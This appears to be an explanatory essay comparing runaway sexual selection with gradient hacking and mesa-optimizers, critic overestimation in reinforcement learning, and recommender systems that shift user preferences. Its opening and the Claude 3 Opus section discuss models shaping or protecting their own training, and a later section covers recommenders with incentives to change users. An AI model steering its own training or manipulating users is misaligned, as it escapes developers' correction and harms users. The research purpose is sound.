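The proxy then matters more to reproduction than the quality it stood for. A male with a smaller tail would be more agile and need less food, but he would get fewer mates, so the population doesn't return to small tails. Kidd compares this to a gradient hacker that adds an artificial penalty to hide the benefit of some change. He adds that if predators became more dangerous or food scarcer, peacocks would do much worse than their plainer ancestors, just as the red-seeking agent does badly in a new maze.

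This account combines two processes that can occur separately. In the first, Goodhart's law with a fixed evaluator, long tails stop indicating health once unhealthy males grow them too, even if peahens keep choosing by the same rule. The second, Fisher's process, also requires the preference to grow because of the tails it has selected. The maze agent has no counterpart to this second process. Its reward for reaching doors never changed, and it fails only because red things and doors no longer occur together. So a system can acquire a harmful proxy goal without anything like sexual selection.

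### Why Kidd thinks it is not gradient hacking

A gradient hacker picks an objective and protects it, whereas no agent picked the peacock's long tail. Kidd adds that Fisher's process can enlarge fairly arbitrary traits, including harmless ones. He also notes that a peahen benefits from having long-tailed sons only because many other females share her taste, while gradient descent has no population and usually adjusts a single network. The closest parallel he can think of is a genetic algorithm, which breeds many candidate solutions together. He also suspects that natural selection is noisier than gradient descent and more likely to get stuck.

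*Tessellating Hills* (2020), a small experiment prompted by Wentworth's post, suggests that a loop can reinforce itself without a population. It uses gradient descent with a little random noise to minimise a function that has roughly the form

$$L(x) = -x_0 + \varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j\, f_j(x)$$

where each $f_j$ is a bumpy pattern made of random sine waves and $\varepsilon$ is small. The first term rewards steady movement along $x_0$. The second makes pattern $j$ stronger the further the search has moved in direction $j$. If a pattern happens to push the search in the direction that strengthens it, it grows.

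For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Some of them then grew rapidly as a combination of patterns reinforced itself, and by step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley. The function's author concedes that it is contrived and gives little evidence of how common such demons are in practice. One reader found the same result with a single pattern, and suspected that the search catches on the first suitable ridge, without any competition between patterns. Another tried 1,000 dimensions and saw what looked like an approach to a minimum, but wasn't sure the settings suited a function of that size.

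The experiment weakens the argument from population but does little to strengthen the analogy between the network and the peacock. The evaluator here is the function $L$, which stays fixed throughout the search. Only the search's position changes, and therefore the local slope. The gradient hacker in Hubinger's story also exploits a fixed loss. Fisher's theory, by contrast, requires peahens' preferences to change from one generation to the next.

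### Making the outer pressure stronger

Kidd recommends that the outer optimizer apply more selection pressure than the inner one can. For example, someone who wanted agile peacocks should raise them where any excess plumage immediately makes them more vulnerable to predators and hunger.

In the worked example, this advice succeeds for as long as the pressure lasts. With $B = 0.2$, the ornament ran away when natural selection pushed it back by a tenth of its length. If the push is three tenths, the gradient becomes

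$$s = y - \frac{3z}{10}, \qquad \Delta s = \frac{B - 0.3}{2}\,s$$

and shrinks by 5% a generation, so the ornament settles at 1. But the preference has meanwhile risen from 0.1 to 0.3. If the predators later leave and the push drops back to a tenth, $s$ jumps to 0.2. The runaway then begins at twice the speed it would have had at the start. Strong selection against the ornament has kept it small while leaving a larger preference in place.

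"Inner pressure" is harder to define for a network than for peahens, whose choice of mates determines which genes are passed on. A mesa-optimizer's choice of plan determines what the network does, but gradient descent still determines how the weights change. The network's choices put pressure on its own weights only if they affect what it learns from. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions determine which situations it encounters. Kidd lists this kind of selective sampling among the ways a gradient hacker might work.

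### Mates who weigh attractiveness against survival

A commenter on Kidd's post doubts that sexual selection can produce positive feedback at all. Suppose the best value of a male trait for survival is 0, but females have come to prefer 0.5. A female wants sons who will attract the next generation of females, which favours 0.5, and who will survive, which favours 0, so the best compromise lies in between. If every generation settles halfway, the preferred value falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125, until no preference is left.

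Kidd gives two replies. First, males who survive with a high $X$ may be fitter on average, so choosing them remains sensible in every generation and does harm only if the environment changes. That would make the trait an honest signal, but it doesn't explain why the preference would exceed what the signal justifies. Second, selection for $X$ might gain enough momentum to continue for several generations after the trait has become harmful on balance. Kidd calls this mechanism temporary, and the commenter answers that selection would then favor females who avoid high $X$.

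Another commenter points out that daughters inherit their father's general health but not his tail. If the surviving males are all about equally fit, the one with the longest tail must have other strengths that make up for it, and his daughters will inherit those strengths without the burden of the tail. A peahen should therefore choose the male with the longest tail. This is a version of the good-genes theory, but it explains the preference by a benefit outside the feedback loop and doesn't show how the loop could run away.

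Lande's model is a better answer to the objection. The first commenter treats a female's preference as the choice that benefits her most, given what other females do. In Lande's model, a preference doesn't have to benefit anyone, because it spreads only through its genetic link with the ornament.

The gradient $s$ already includes the effects of both deaths and matings. While it is positive, males with longer tails leave more offspring overall, even though more of them die young. When it reaches zero, the extra matings offset the extra deaths, so a female would gain nothing by choosing a slightly plainer mate. This is why the preference doubles and stays there in the stable version of the worked example, when by the commenter's reasoning it should have faded away.

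Still, the commenter is partly right. The argument assumes that females have a favourite value of $X$, and preferences of that kind rarely run away. The argument also holds when being choosy lowers a female's fitness. Selection then weakens the preference because searching for a mate is a burden, not because sons survive poorly, but the feedback is still negative.

### Mate choice as a mesa-optimizer

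A stronger claim in discussions of AI safety is that mate choice as a whole is a misaligned mesa-optimizer that has done more than natural selection to shape animals. On this view, mate choice tests animals against each other rather than against their surroundings, as a cold winter does. The choices of one generation produce both the candidates and the choosers of the next, much as a chess program can improve by playing itself. Animals that mate selectively within their own species would then adapt faster than others. This would explain why sexual reproduction is so widespread despite being slower than cloning, and why animals put so much effort into competing with their own kind. But the process favours gaining a larger share of the next generation than one's rivals, which need not help any animal survive.

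Each round of mate choice creates the conditions for the next, and Fisher's loop depends on this, but that doesn't make mate choice an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that searches using an objective it represents, and they warn against thinking of it as a separate agent inside the system. A peahen that compares several males may fit this definition in a small way, but the mating of a whole species doesn't, because the objective isn't represented anywhere.

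A larger share of the next generation is not a new objective either, because under any kind of natural selection a gene spreads by becoming more common than its alternatives. The account of why sex is widespread also relies on a thought experiment about populations of game-playing bots, in which selection favours strategies for their pay-off a million generations later. This is a weakness because selection acts on present differences in reproduction. Species that adapt quickly may outlast others, but this is a separate process, and it is too slow to save a gene that is losing within its own population.

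If evolution has produced a mesa-optimizer, the human brain is a better candidate, and Hubinger and colleagues use it as their example. People make plans to reach goals, but few care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

### Objections to the evolutionary analogy

People often use the brain analogy to warn about AI. Evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, but humans want other things, so training may go wrong in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues present evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist. They say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny.

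One objection is that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours something, not a target. Suppose a pigeon breeder likes broad tails and lets broad-tailed birds raise twice as many chicks as the others. Genes for broad tails then have twice the fitness of their alternatives. That figure measures how strongly he favours broad tails, but it would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness.

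Selection in the wild doesn't always favour the same trait. When soot darkened English trees, birds caught more of the pale peppered moths and dark ones spread, and when the air became cleaner the pale ones returned. A developer who scores every answer by the same rule is more like a pigeon breeder with a fixed preference than like the moths' changing surroundings. Selection can also leave a whole population producing fewer offspring. A bush that grows a trunk may shade out its neighbours and spread, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood and bear less fruit. People were selected to want sex and to look after children, among other things, and most still do both, so their behaviour may have strayed less from what selection favoured than the warning about proxy goals implies.

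This objection also affects Kidd's third premise. He writes that the peacock's fitness has fallen overall, but biologists include mating success in fitness. While tails were growing, longer-tailed males were fitter because their advantage in mating outweighed their disadvantage in survival. Evolution has no goal that the peacock could fail to meet, whereas a trained network can fail to meet its developer's goal.

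The objection removes one reason to expect training to miss its target, but it doesn't show that training will succeed. The agent in the maze had a perfectly consistent reward and still learned to seek red things.

A second objection is that the outer search has more control over the inner one in machine learning than in evolution. Evolution changes a genome once a generation, guided by little more than how many offspring each animal had, and it cannot write what an animal has learned into its genes. A brain adjusts itself throughout life, so human culture could change people's behaviour long before selection could respond. Gradient descent changes the network's weights directly and repeatedly, so if an internal search begins to give bad results in training, the next updates can weaken it.

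Language models that reason at length before answering reduce this difference, because they can now do a lot of search between training updates. They don't remove it, because developers can train on the reasoning itself, while evolution can act on an animal's thoughts only through the animal's behavior.

This second objection applies less to the peacock than to the brain. Predators and peahens act on the same genes at the same rate, so sexual selection never had the speed advantage that human learning has. If Fisher's process is a useful model for AI, it will be in cases where the evaluator and what it evaluates change at similar speeds.

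### What a trained network would need

Sexual selection could explain a trained system's proxy goals only if the system had an evaluator that training can change and whose choices affect what the next round of training reinforces. A network trained on fixed labels has no such evaluator, even if it is a mesa-optimizer.

It would also need something to replace the genetic link between ornament and preference. Lande's equations can be written together as

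$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta z\\ \Delta y\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}G & B\\ B & H\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $H$ is the genetic variance of the preference. The zero means that selection does not act on the preference directly, and $B$ moves it anyway. If $z$ and $y$ were instead two separate weights in a network, and only $z$ affected the loss, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ would give

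$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta z\\ \Delta y\end{pmatrix} = \eta\begin{pmatrix}s\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and $y$ would never change. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss, so nothing carries the preference along. In this respect it resembles the commenter's calculating females more than Lande's. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It would gradually erase an idle preference, much as a cost of choosing does in birds.

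The trait and the criterion could still become linked if both depend on the same weights, as they may when a language model judges its own answers. Developers could also create the link from outside the network by retraining the evaluator on the policy's outputs. In either case, the feedback would run away only if the link were strong compared with anything that anchors the evaluator, such as fresh human labels.

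Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, may be the nearest thing to a real example. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, develops an idea from the pseudonymous writer Janus about the model's habit of explaining its good intentions, even in notes it has been told are private. A language model's next words depend on the words it has already written, so a statement of good intentions makes a well-intentioned answer more likely. If the answer earns a reward, training strengthens whatever produced it, including the habit of stating good intentions, so the model makes more such statements in the next round. Starlight believes that this loop made the model's values unusually robust, in which case the runaway would have been welcome. Starlight accepts that most of this isn't gradient hacking in Hubinger's sense, because the model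 doesn't appear to plan its own training except in some experiments where researchers told it how the training would work.

The evidence for the loop is thin. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* (2026) reports an early result in which training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 towards a particular character made it explain its motives more often. This supports the step from training to statements, but doesn't show whether the statements make the next round of training more effective. A reward model that scored professions of virtue highly would produce the same habit, and Starlight thinks that explanation is probably partly true. The reward model would then be a fixed evaluator, and the policy would move towards what it scores highly. Even if Starlight's account is correct, only the policy changes, so the loop is closer to the one in *Tessellating Hills* than to Fisher's.

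Kidd suggests turning ecological models of runaway selection into small machine-learning experiments. One experiment could train two copies of a system with a learned evaluator and freeze the evaluator in one copy after the first round. If the trait being scored grows just as much in both copies, later changes to the evaluator did not contribute to that growth, and runaway sexual selection is the wrong comparison for that system.

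## Learned value estimates and the policies that train them

Actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic, a network that estimates how good the actor's actions are. Unlike a fixed set of labels, the critic changes during training.

Suppose the actor controls a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. For each movement the robot could make, the critic predicts the total reward that will follow, counting later rewards for less. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, and a reward 100 steps later for about 37%. Training shifts the actor towards the movements the critic rates highest. In this example, the critic's ratings are the criterion, and the actor's way of moving is the trait.

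The critic could wait until the robot falls over and then learn from the total reward it earned. But this is slow, and the totals vary a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods usually move the rating of action $a$ in state $s$ towards a target that is available after a single step:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for that step, and $Q(s',a')$ is the critic's rating of what the actor does next. Training the critic on its own estimates for later steps is called bootstrapping. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias, because the targets are less noisy but include any error in the critic.

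A critic has to keep changing even when training is going well. The reward that follows a movement depends on how well the actor moves afterwards, so the correct rating changes as the actor improves. For this reason, *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats the critic's learning as a tracking problem. Detecting a runaway therefore requires comparing the critic's ratings with the reward the current actor earns.

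### Why errors favour overestimation

Suppose several actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each rating is right on average, but the highest rating probably has a positive error. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that with $m$ actions the highest rating is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That is 1/3 with two actions and 0.89 with 18, the number of actions in the full set of Atari controls. They also prove that, even if the errors are not independent, the highest rating is always too high when the ratings average to the true value across the actions but are not all correct.

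Bootstrapping spreads this error to earlier states. Q-learning, an older method with no separate actor, always bootstraps from the highest-rated next action. If taking the maximum adds 0.01 at every step, the excess $e$ in the ratings settles at $e = 0.99$, the solution of $e = 0.99\,(e + 0.01)$. The loop enlarges the error about a hundredfold but doesn't run away, because each pass multiplies the existing error by only 0.99.

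In practice, the errors in the ratings differ between actions, so they can change which action is rated highest. If all ratings were too high by the same amount, the policy would be unaffected. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the ratings of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, ended well above the rewards it obtained. In two games where the excess was extreme, scores dropped when the overestimation began. A version that overestimated less also scored much higher on several games, which is better evidence of harm than the timing of the drops alone.

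### A critic that runs away on its own

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. There is never any reward, so both states are worth zero. The critic has a single weight, $w$, and estimates the value of the first state as $w$ and the second as $2w$. Both estimates could be made exactly right by setting $w$ to zero.

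Suppose training updates only the first state, with step size $\alpha$. Its target is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$, so each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \bigl(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\bigr)\,w$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. If $w$ starts at 1, it is about 2.5 after ten updates and about 11,500 after a hundred.

This happens because the two ratings share a weight. Raising the first rating towards the second also raises the second by twice as much, so the gap between them grows. The evaluator's estimates run away through their own feedback before any policy is added, even though every update includes the true reward of zero. This differs from the overestimation described earlier, because a negative $w$ would run away downwards just as fast.

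Updating the second state would help, because its target of $1.98w$ is slightly below its rating of $2w$. Each such update multiplies $w$ by 0.996, so it takes about 24 of them to undo one update of the first state. A system that learned from its own path through the states would make that many, because it would leave the first state once and then stay in the second. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a case where 99% of the data come from the first state, and finds that the correct value is a repelling equilibrium, from which any small error grows. By the same arithmetic, $w$ shrinks only if at least 96% of the updates come from the second state.

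The critic here combines three features that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad: it bootstraps, it uses shared weights to rate many states, and it learns off-policy, meaning from data that don't match the behaviour it is evaluating. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of these are safe. TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, used the first two but learned from its own current play, which may be why it succeeded.

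### How often this happens in practice

DQN has all three ingredients and still learned to play many games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of it three times on each of 57 Atari games. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted the runs in which an estimate exceeded that limit.

With standard Q-learning, ratings rose above 100 in 61% of runs. The figure was 94% when the target included one step of real reward before the critic's estimate, and 21% when it included ten. Ratings frequently passed a million but then usually came back below 100, and no run diverged without bound. The two-state example behaved similarly when the critic had a second adjustable weight, which let it change the two ratings in different proportions.

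True runaway was rare in these experiments, but huge temporary errors were common, and runs that had them tended to score badly. Some runs with ratings around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the ratings kept the actions in roughly the right order. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger, more flexible networks to diverge less, but with Q-learning the share of runs with these errors rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones.

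*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for real reward to start the loop. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its rating for that action in both the current state and the next one, which looks similar. That action then tends to have the highest rating in the next state, which raises the target for the first. If training keeps replaying this one step, the rating climbs to $r/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for a reward of 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$. This would be correct if the reward came at every step forever. In the game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues found that the highest-rated next action was often a repeat of the previous one. That fits their account, but continuing in the same direction is often right in a maze game, so the repeats alone don't show that the critic was wrong.

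### Adding the actor

A robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so an actor-critic method can't compare them all and pick the best-rated one. Instead, it changes the actor slightly in the direction that raises the critic's ratings. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) prove in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that overestimation can arise here as well. A small step chosen using the critic raises the critic's rating at least as much as a step chosen using the true values would, but raises the true value no more than that step would. If the critic was right on average beforehand, it will now tend to rate the actor too highly.

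The actor's new action then enters the critic's next targets at its inflated rating, which closes the loop. Fujimoto and colleagues tested an existing method, DDPG, on a simulated hopping robot and a simulated two-legged walker. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the reward the actor then earned over 1,000 episodes, and found clear overestimation.

Fujimoto and colleagues also trained a critic on the hopping robot, once with a fixed actor and once with an actor that kept learning from the critic. With the fixed actor, the critic's estimates settled at similar values however quickly the bootstrapped targets changed. With the learning actor, they diverged when the targets changed quickly. This shows that a critic that is stable with a fixed actor can become unstable when its ratings train the actor. The experiment used only one simulated robot, but it tested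 the whole feedback loop, which the fly-breeding experiments did not.

### What the remedies do to the loop

A target network is a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. With it, changes in the ratings take longer to affect later ratings, which leaves more time for real rewards to correct an error, but the direction of the feedback stays the same. In the two-state example, if the copy were refreshed every 100 updates, $w$ would nearly double between refreshes instead of growing 11,500-fold, but it would still grow without limit. Fujimoto and colleagues also slow the actor's half of the loop by updating the actor only once for every two updates of the critic.

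Including more steps of real reward weakens the coupling itself. With $n$ steps, the first state's target is $2\gamma^n w$, so the runaway stops once $2 \times 0.99^n$ is below 1. The coupling in that example is so strong that this takes 69 steps. But longer returns are noisier, and if they come from an older policy, they may be poor evidence about the current one.

Using two critics makes it harder for an error to sustain itself. In double Q-learning, one critic selects the next action and the other rates it, so a chance overestimate by the first does not automatically enter the target. The 2015 fix for DQN used the target network, a delayed copy of the first critic, as the second. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that the copy shares many of the original's errors, so some overestimation remains. They trained two critics on different samples, each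 bootstrapping from the other. This reduced overestimation further and beat the earlier fix on 47 of 57 Atari games.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that even two separately trained critics were not independent enough, since they learned from the same stored experience and from each other. Their method, TD3, therefore uses the lower of the two ratings:

$$r + \gamma \min\bigl(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\bigr)$$

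They also trained TD3 without this minimum, to see how much it contributed.

| Simulated robot | Average score, full TD3 | Average score, without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the lower rating helped greatly on three robots and not at all on the fourth, so overestimation does more harm in some tasks than in others. It can also make the critic underrate actions. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overrating them, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so their errors don't spread through the policy. But an actor that avoids a good action also won't collect the reward that would correct its rating.

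Accurate ratings alone may not improve the actor. In a small test in *CARE-VI* (2026), a critic that both selected and rated actions developed a persistent positive bias, while a separate evaluator kept the bias near zero. The actions chosen in the two cases were about equally far from the best one until the method also considered disagreement between critics when ranking actions.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions matters most when a system learns from a fixed dataset. If the critic overrates an action that the data don't contain, the system cannot try the action and correct the estimate. Conservative Q-learning, which *A Tutorial* (2025) discusses as a practical form of pessimism, lowers the ratings of such actions relative to those in the data. This keeps the actor to actions whose real outcomes the critic can learn from. *B3C* (2025) instead caps the critic's targets at the highest total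 reward in the dataset. The cap stops ratings from growing without limit, but errors below it can still lead the actor to choose worse actions.

### When reward does not reach the critic

True reward constrains the critic in all these methods, but sometimes only weakly, even when the system is free to explore. Many algorithms train the critic on stored experience, and *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) warns that the current actor's actions may differ greatly from the stored ones. Training many times on each piece of experience can also push the critic's estimates beyond what the evidence supports. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) traced failures to learn in this setting to diverging values, and found that a simple normalisation inside the network let learning continue.

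Researchers are still working on overestimation in 2026. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain estimates so that their errors don't compound, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers the target according to its uncertainty. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) discards the highest values in the critic's predicted range, and reports substantially worse performance without this step. These methods keep the feedback loop manageable on standard tasks, but they still require choosing how pessimistic to be.

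Language models pose a different difficulty, because the reward often comes only at the end of a long answer. Their critics commonly learn from a blend of short and long returns, controlled by a number $\lambda$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains that at $\lambda = 1$ only the real return remains, so bootstrapping adds no bias. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a direct weight of only about 0.6% on a token (a word or part of one) 100 places earlier, so the critic's own estimates supply most of the signal. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this decay and a badly initialised critic as the two main reasons why PPO, a standard actor-critic method, failed on long reasoning tasks. *VAPO* (2025) adopts that paper's solution to the decay, which is to train the critic at $\lambda = 1$ while keeping 0.95 for the actor.

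A bad critic can be worse than having no critic. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a randomly initialised critic made the policy collapse immediately. It also reports that when an episode was cut short, assuming no further reward worked better than using the critic's estimate.

Many developers now train models without a critic. *Le Critique* (2026) describes a shift to methods such as GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the critics that remain in language-model training serve only to reduce noise. They supply a baseline, so an answer counts as good if it receives more reward than the critic predicted. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) notes that a baseline does not change what training optimises on average, which makes the critic's errors less dangerous.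 With full returns, the actor gains nothing from an action merely because the critic overrates it, which breaks the loop that Fujimoto and colleagues found. Using a baseline does not correct errors in the reward itself, which in RLHF comes from a reward model.

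## Recommender systems and the tastes of their users

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees, usually by predicting what she will click on. She is the evaluator, her interests are the criterion, and the mix of items in her feed is the trait. The system learns from her clicks, but nobody can directly observe how much she likes an item. In actor-critic learning, by contrast, a developer can compare the critic's ratings with the reward the actor earns.

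Suppose she watches a video about sharpening knives, and a month later most of her feed is about knives and she enjoys it. One explanation is passive drift, in which she has come to like what she sees often, as the letter-writer did. Another is that the system had an incentive to change her tastes, as Bob's did, because the company trained it to maximise her viewing over many months and knife enthusiasts watch more than other people. Showing her fewer knife videos would slow passive drift, but a system with an incentive to change her tastes might find another way to do so unless the company also changed what training rewards.

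### Tastes that drift towards the feed

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models passive drift with four variables. At step $t$, a user's interest in item $a$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is large if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. The system uses its internal model, $\theta_t$, to pick a few items, $a_t$, and records her feedback, $c_t$, such as clicks. That feedback changes the system's model, as in any recommender, but here it can also change the user's interests.

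A user's interests are called degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The degeneracy is weak if the distance $\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert$ eventually exceeds any limit, though it may shrink again afterwards, and strong if the distance goes to infinity.

To find out when interest degenerates, they first remove the system's choice by showing one item forever. Interest degenerates weakly if there is a threshold above which it always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. For strong degeneracy, each step must also have a maximum size, and at the extremes interest must on average move outwards by at least some fixed amount.

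Weak degeneracy can occur without any reinforcement. For example, a score that goes up or down by one at each toss of a coin meets the definition. Strong degeneracy is closer to runaway, and it depends on how people with extreme interests respond to more of the same. Someone who has watched 200 knife videos might get keener with each new one or gradually lose interest, and we can only find out which from data about people.

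Jiang and colleagues then let the system choose what to show again, in a simulation with one user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the system showed her five items. Clicking an item raised her interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it lowered her interest by the same amount. A recommender that picked at random changed her interests slowly. One that knew her interests exactly and always showed her the top five changed them much faster, and two standard learning algorithms fell in between. With all but the random recommender, her feed and her strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Accurate prediction strengthens the coupling here because the system keeps showing her what she already likes.

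Under the simulation's own rule, interest in about half the items does not go to infinity, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does for every item. They drew the fixed amounts from a range centred on zero, and a negative amount makes an item less appealing each time she clicks on it, like a song she hears too often. Her interest in such an item keeps returning towards zero. The simulation therefore contains both positive and negative feedback, and a recommender that favours the items she currently likes most ends up showing those with positive feedback.

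### Exploration and new items

Adding randomness to a recommender can slow degeneration. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests, a little noise sped up degeneration, because the system found items whose appeal grew faster than that of the user's existing favourites. More noise slowed it down. When the set of items is fixed, even purely random recommendations only delay degeneration, since every item keeps coming back.

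Their other remedy is to keep adding items, so that none appears too often. If five items appear at each step and no item may appear more than 20 times, the system needs a new item every four steps. In general, the pool must grow at least in proportion to time. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the random recommender and one of the learning algorithms seemed to stop degenerating when the pool grew only with the square root of time. The other learning algorithm needed proportional growth, and the recommender with access to the user's interests degenerated in every case.

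Slower growth may have succeeded only because the run was short. At that rate, the random recommender shows each original item about 128 times in 10,000 steps, which can move her interest by at most 1.3, but it never stops showing them. New items also help only if liking one doesn't carry over to the next, which Jiang and colleagues assume. A platform can easily find new knife videos, but each one may strengthen the same interest in knives, and the platform can't keep inventing new subjects.

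Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise that assumption and study a system in which items share features. The system keeps an estimate $u$ of the user's tastes, gives an item with features $x$ the score $s = u^\top x$, and predicts that she will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Her real probability of liking it, $\pi$, is slightly more extreme:

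$$\pi - \sigma(s) = \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how easily the recommendations influence her, and $\alpha$ keeps $\pi$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 1, the system predicts that she will like the item 73% of the time, but she likes it 85% of the time. The system raises its estimate to match, but she then likes the item more often than the new estimate predicts.

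Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items' features vary enough, the estimate stops changing only at $u = 0$, where the user has no preferences. From any other starting point, $u$ gets longer with every update. They call this preference amplification and note that it also applies to rare kinds of content.

The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, and by the same formula it soon becomes very slow. At a score of 3, her liking exceeds the prediction by only about 0.002 percentage points, so her tastes would hardly change after that. The model also assumes that her tastes differ from the system's estimate only by exaggerating it, and it leaves out boredom, friends and everything else that might keep her interests stable. Facebook (2021), where three of the four authors worked, says in its summary that recommenders can amplify preferences "for certain user behaviors", which fairly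 describes what the proof supports.

### Training that rewards changing the user

A recommender system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examine when training leads a system to do the second. A learner that gets credit only for its current prediction has no way to learn that today's recommendation makes a user more predictable next week. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, and they look for changes in training that would make the learner act on it.

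One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, and simple learners nearly always did.

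Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, although the reward hadn't changed. Agents that had been cooperating were already benefiting from their earlier moves when the procedure compared them with the others, so it copied them. Developers can therefore add a population to gradient descent, which Kidd thought had none for anything like sexual selection to work on.

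Even without a population, another algorithm cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs while training only on current reward. It mostly repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and those rounds gave high rewards. Training a system on immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if only immediate reward mattered.

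They also built a toy news recommender. Whenever it put an article at the top of a user's page, the user's interest in the article's topic rose, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

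Krueger and colleagues built the drift into this simulation, so it can show that a training method increases drift but not that real readers drift. It also shows why averages can mislead. A site's average reader may look more extreme after a year because readers' views changed or because moderate readers left.

As a remedy, they tested rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's effort to change its users would benefit a different learner. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in the game but failed in the news simulation.

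### Estimating and penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that companies should estimate how a recommender will change people before releasing it. To do this, Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how the users' preferences would develop under the new recommender. They compare the simulated preferences with two reference points that they regard as fairly safe: the users' initial preferences, and the preferences the users would have developed if shown random items.

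Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because checking an estimate of preferences requires knowing the true ones. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were at either of two other places on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The training data contained ten-step histories from 10,000 simulated users. The table shows the total value of users' choices according to three sets of preferences, averaged over 1,000 histories.

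| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement got 31% more of it than the one that optimised only one step ahead. It did this by driving users into a small region of the circle, where they chose things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The one-step recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

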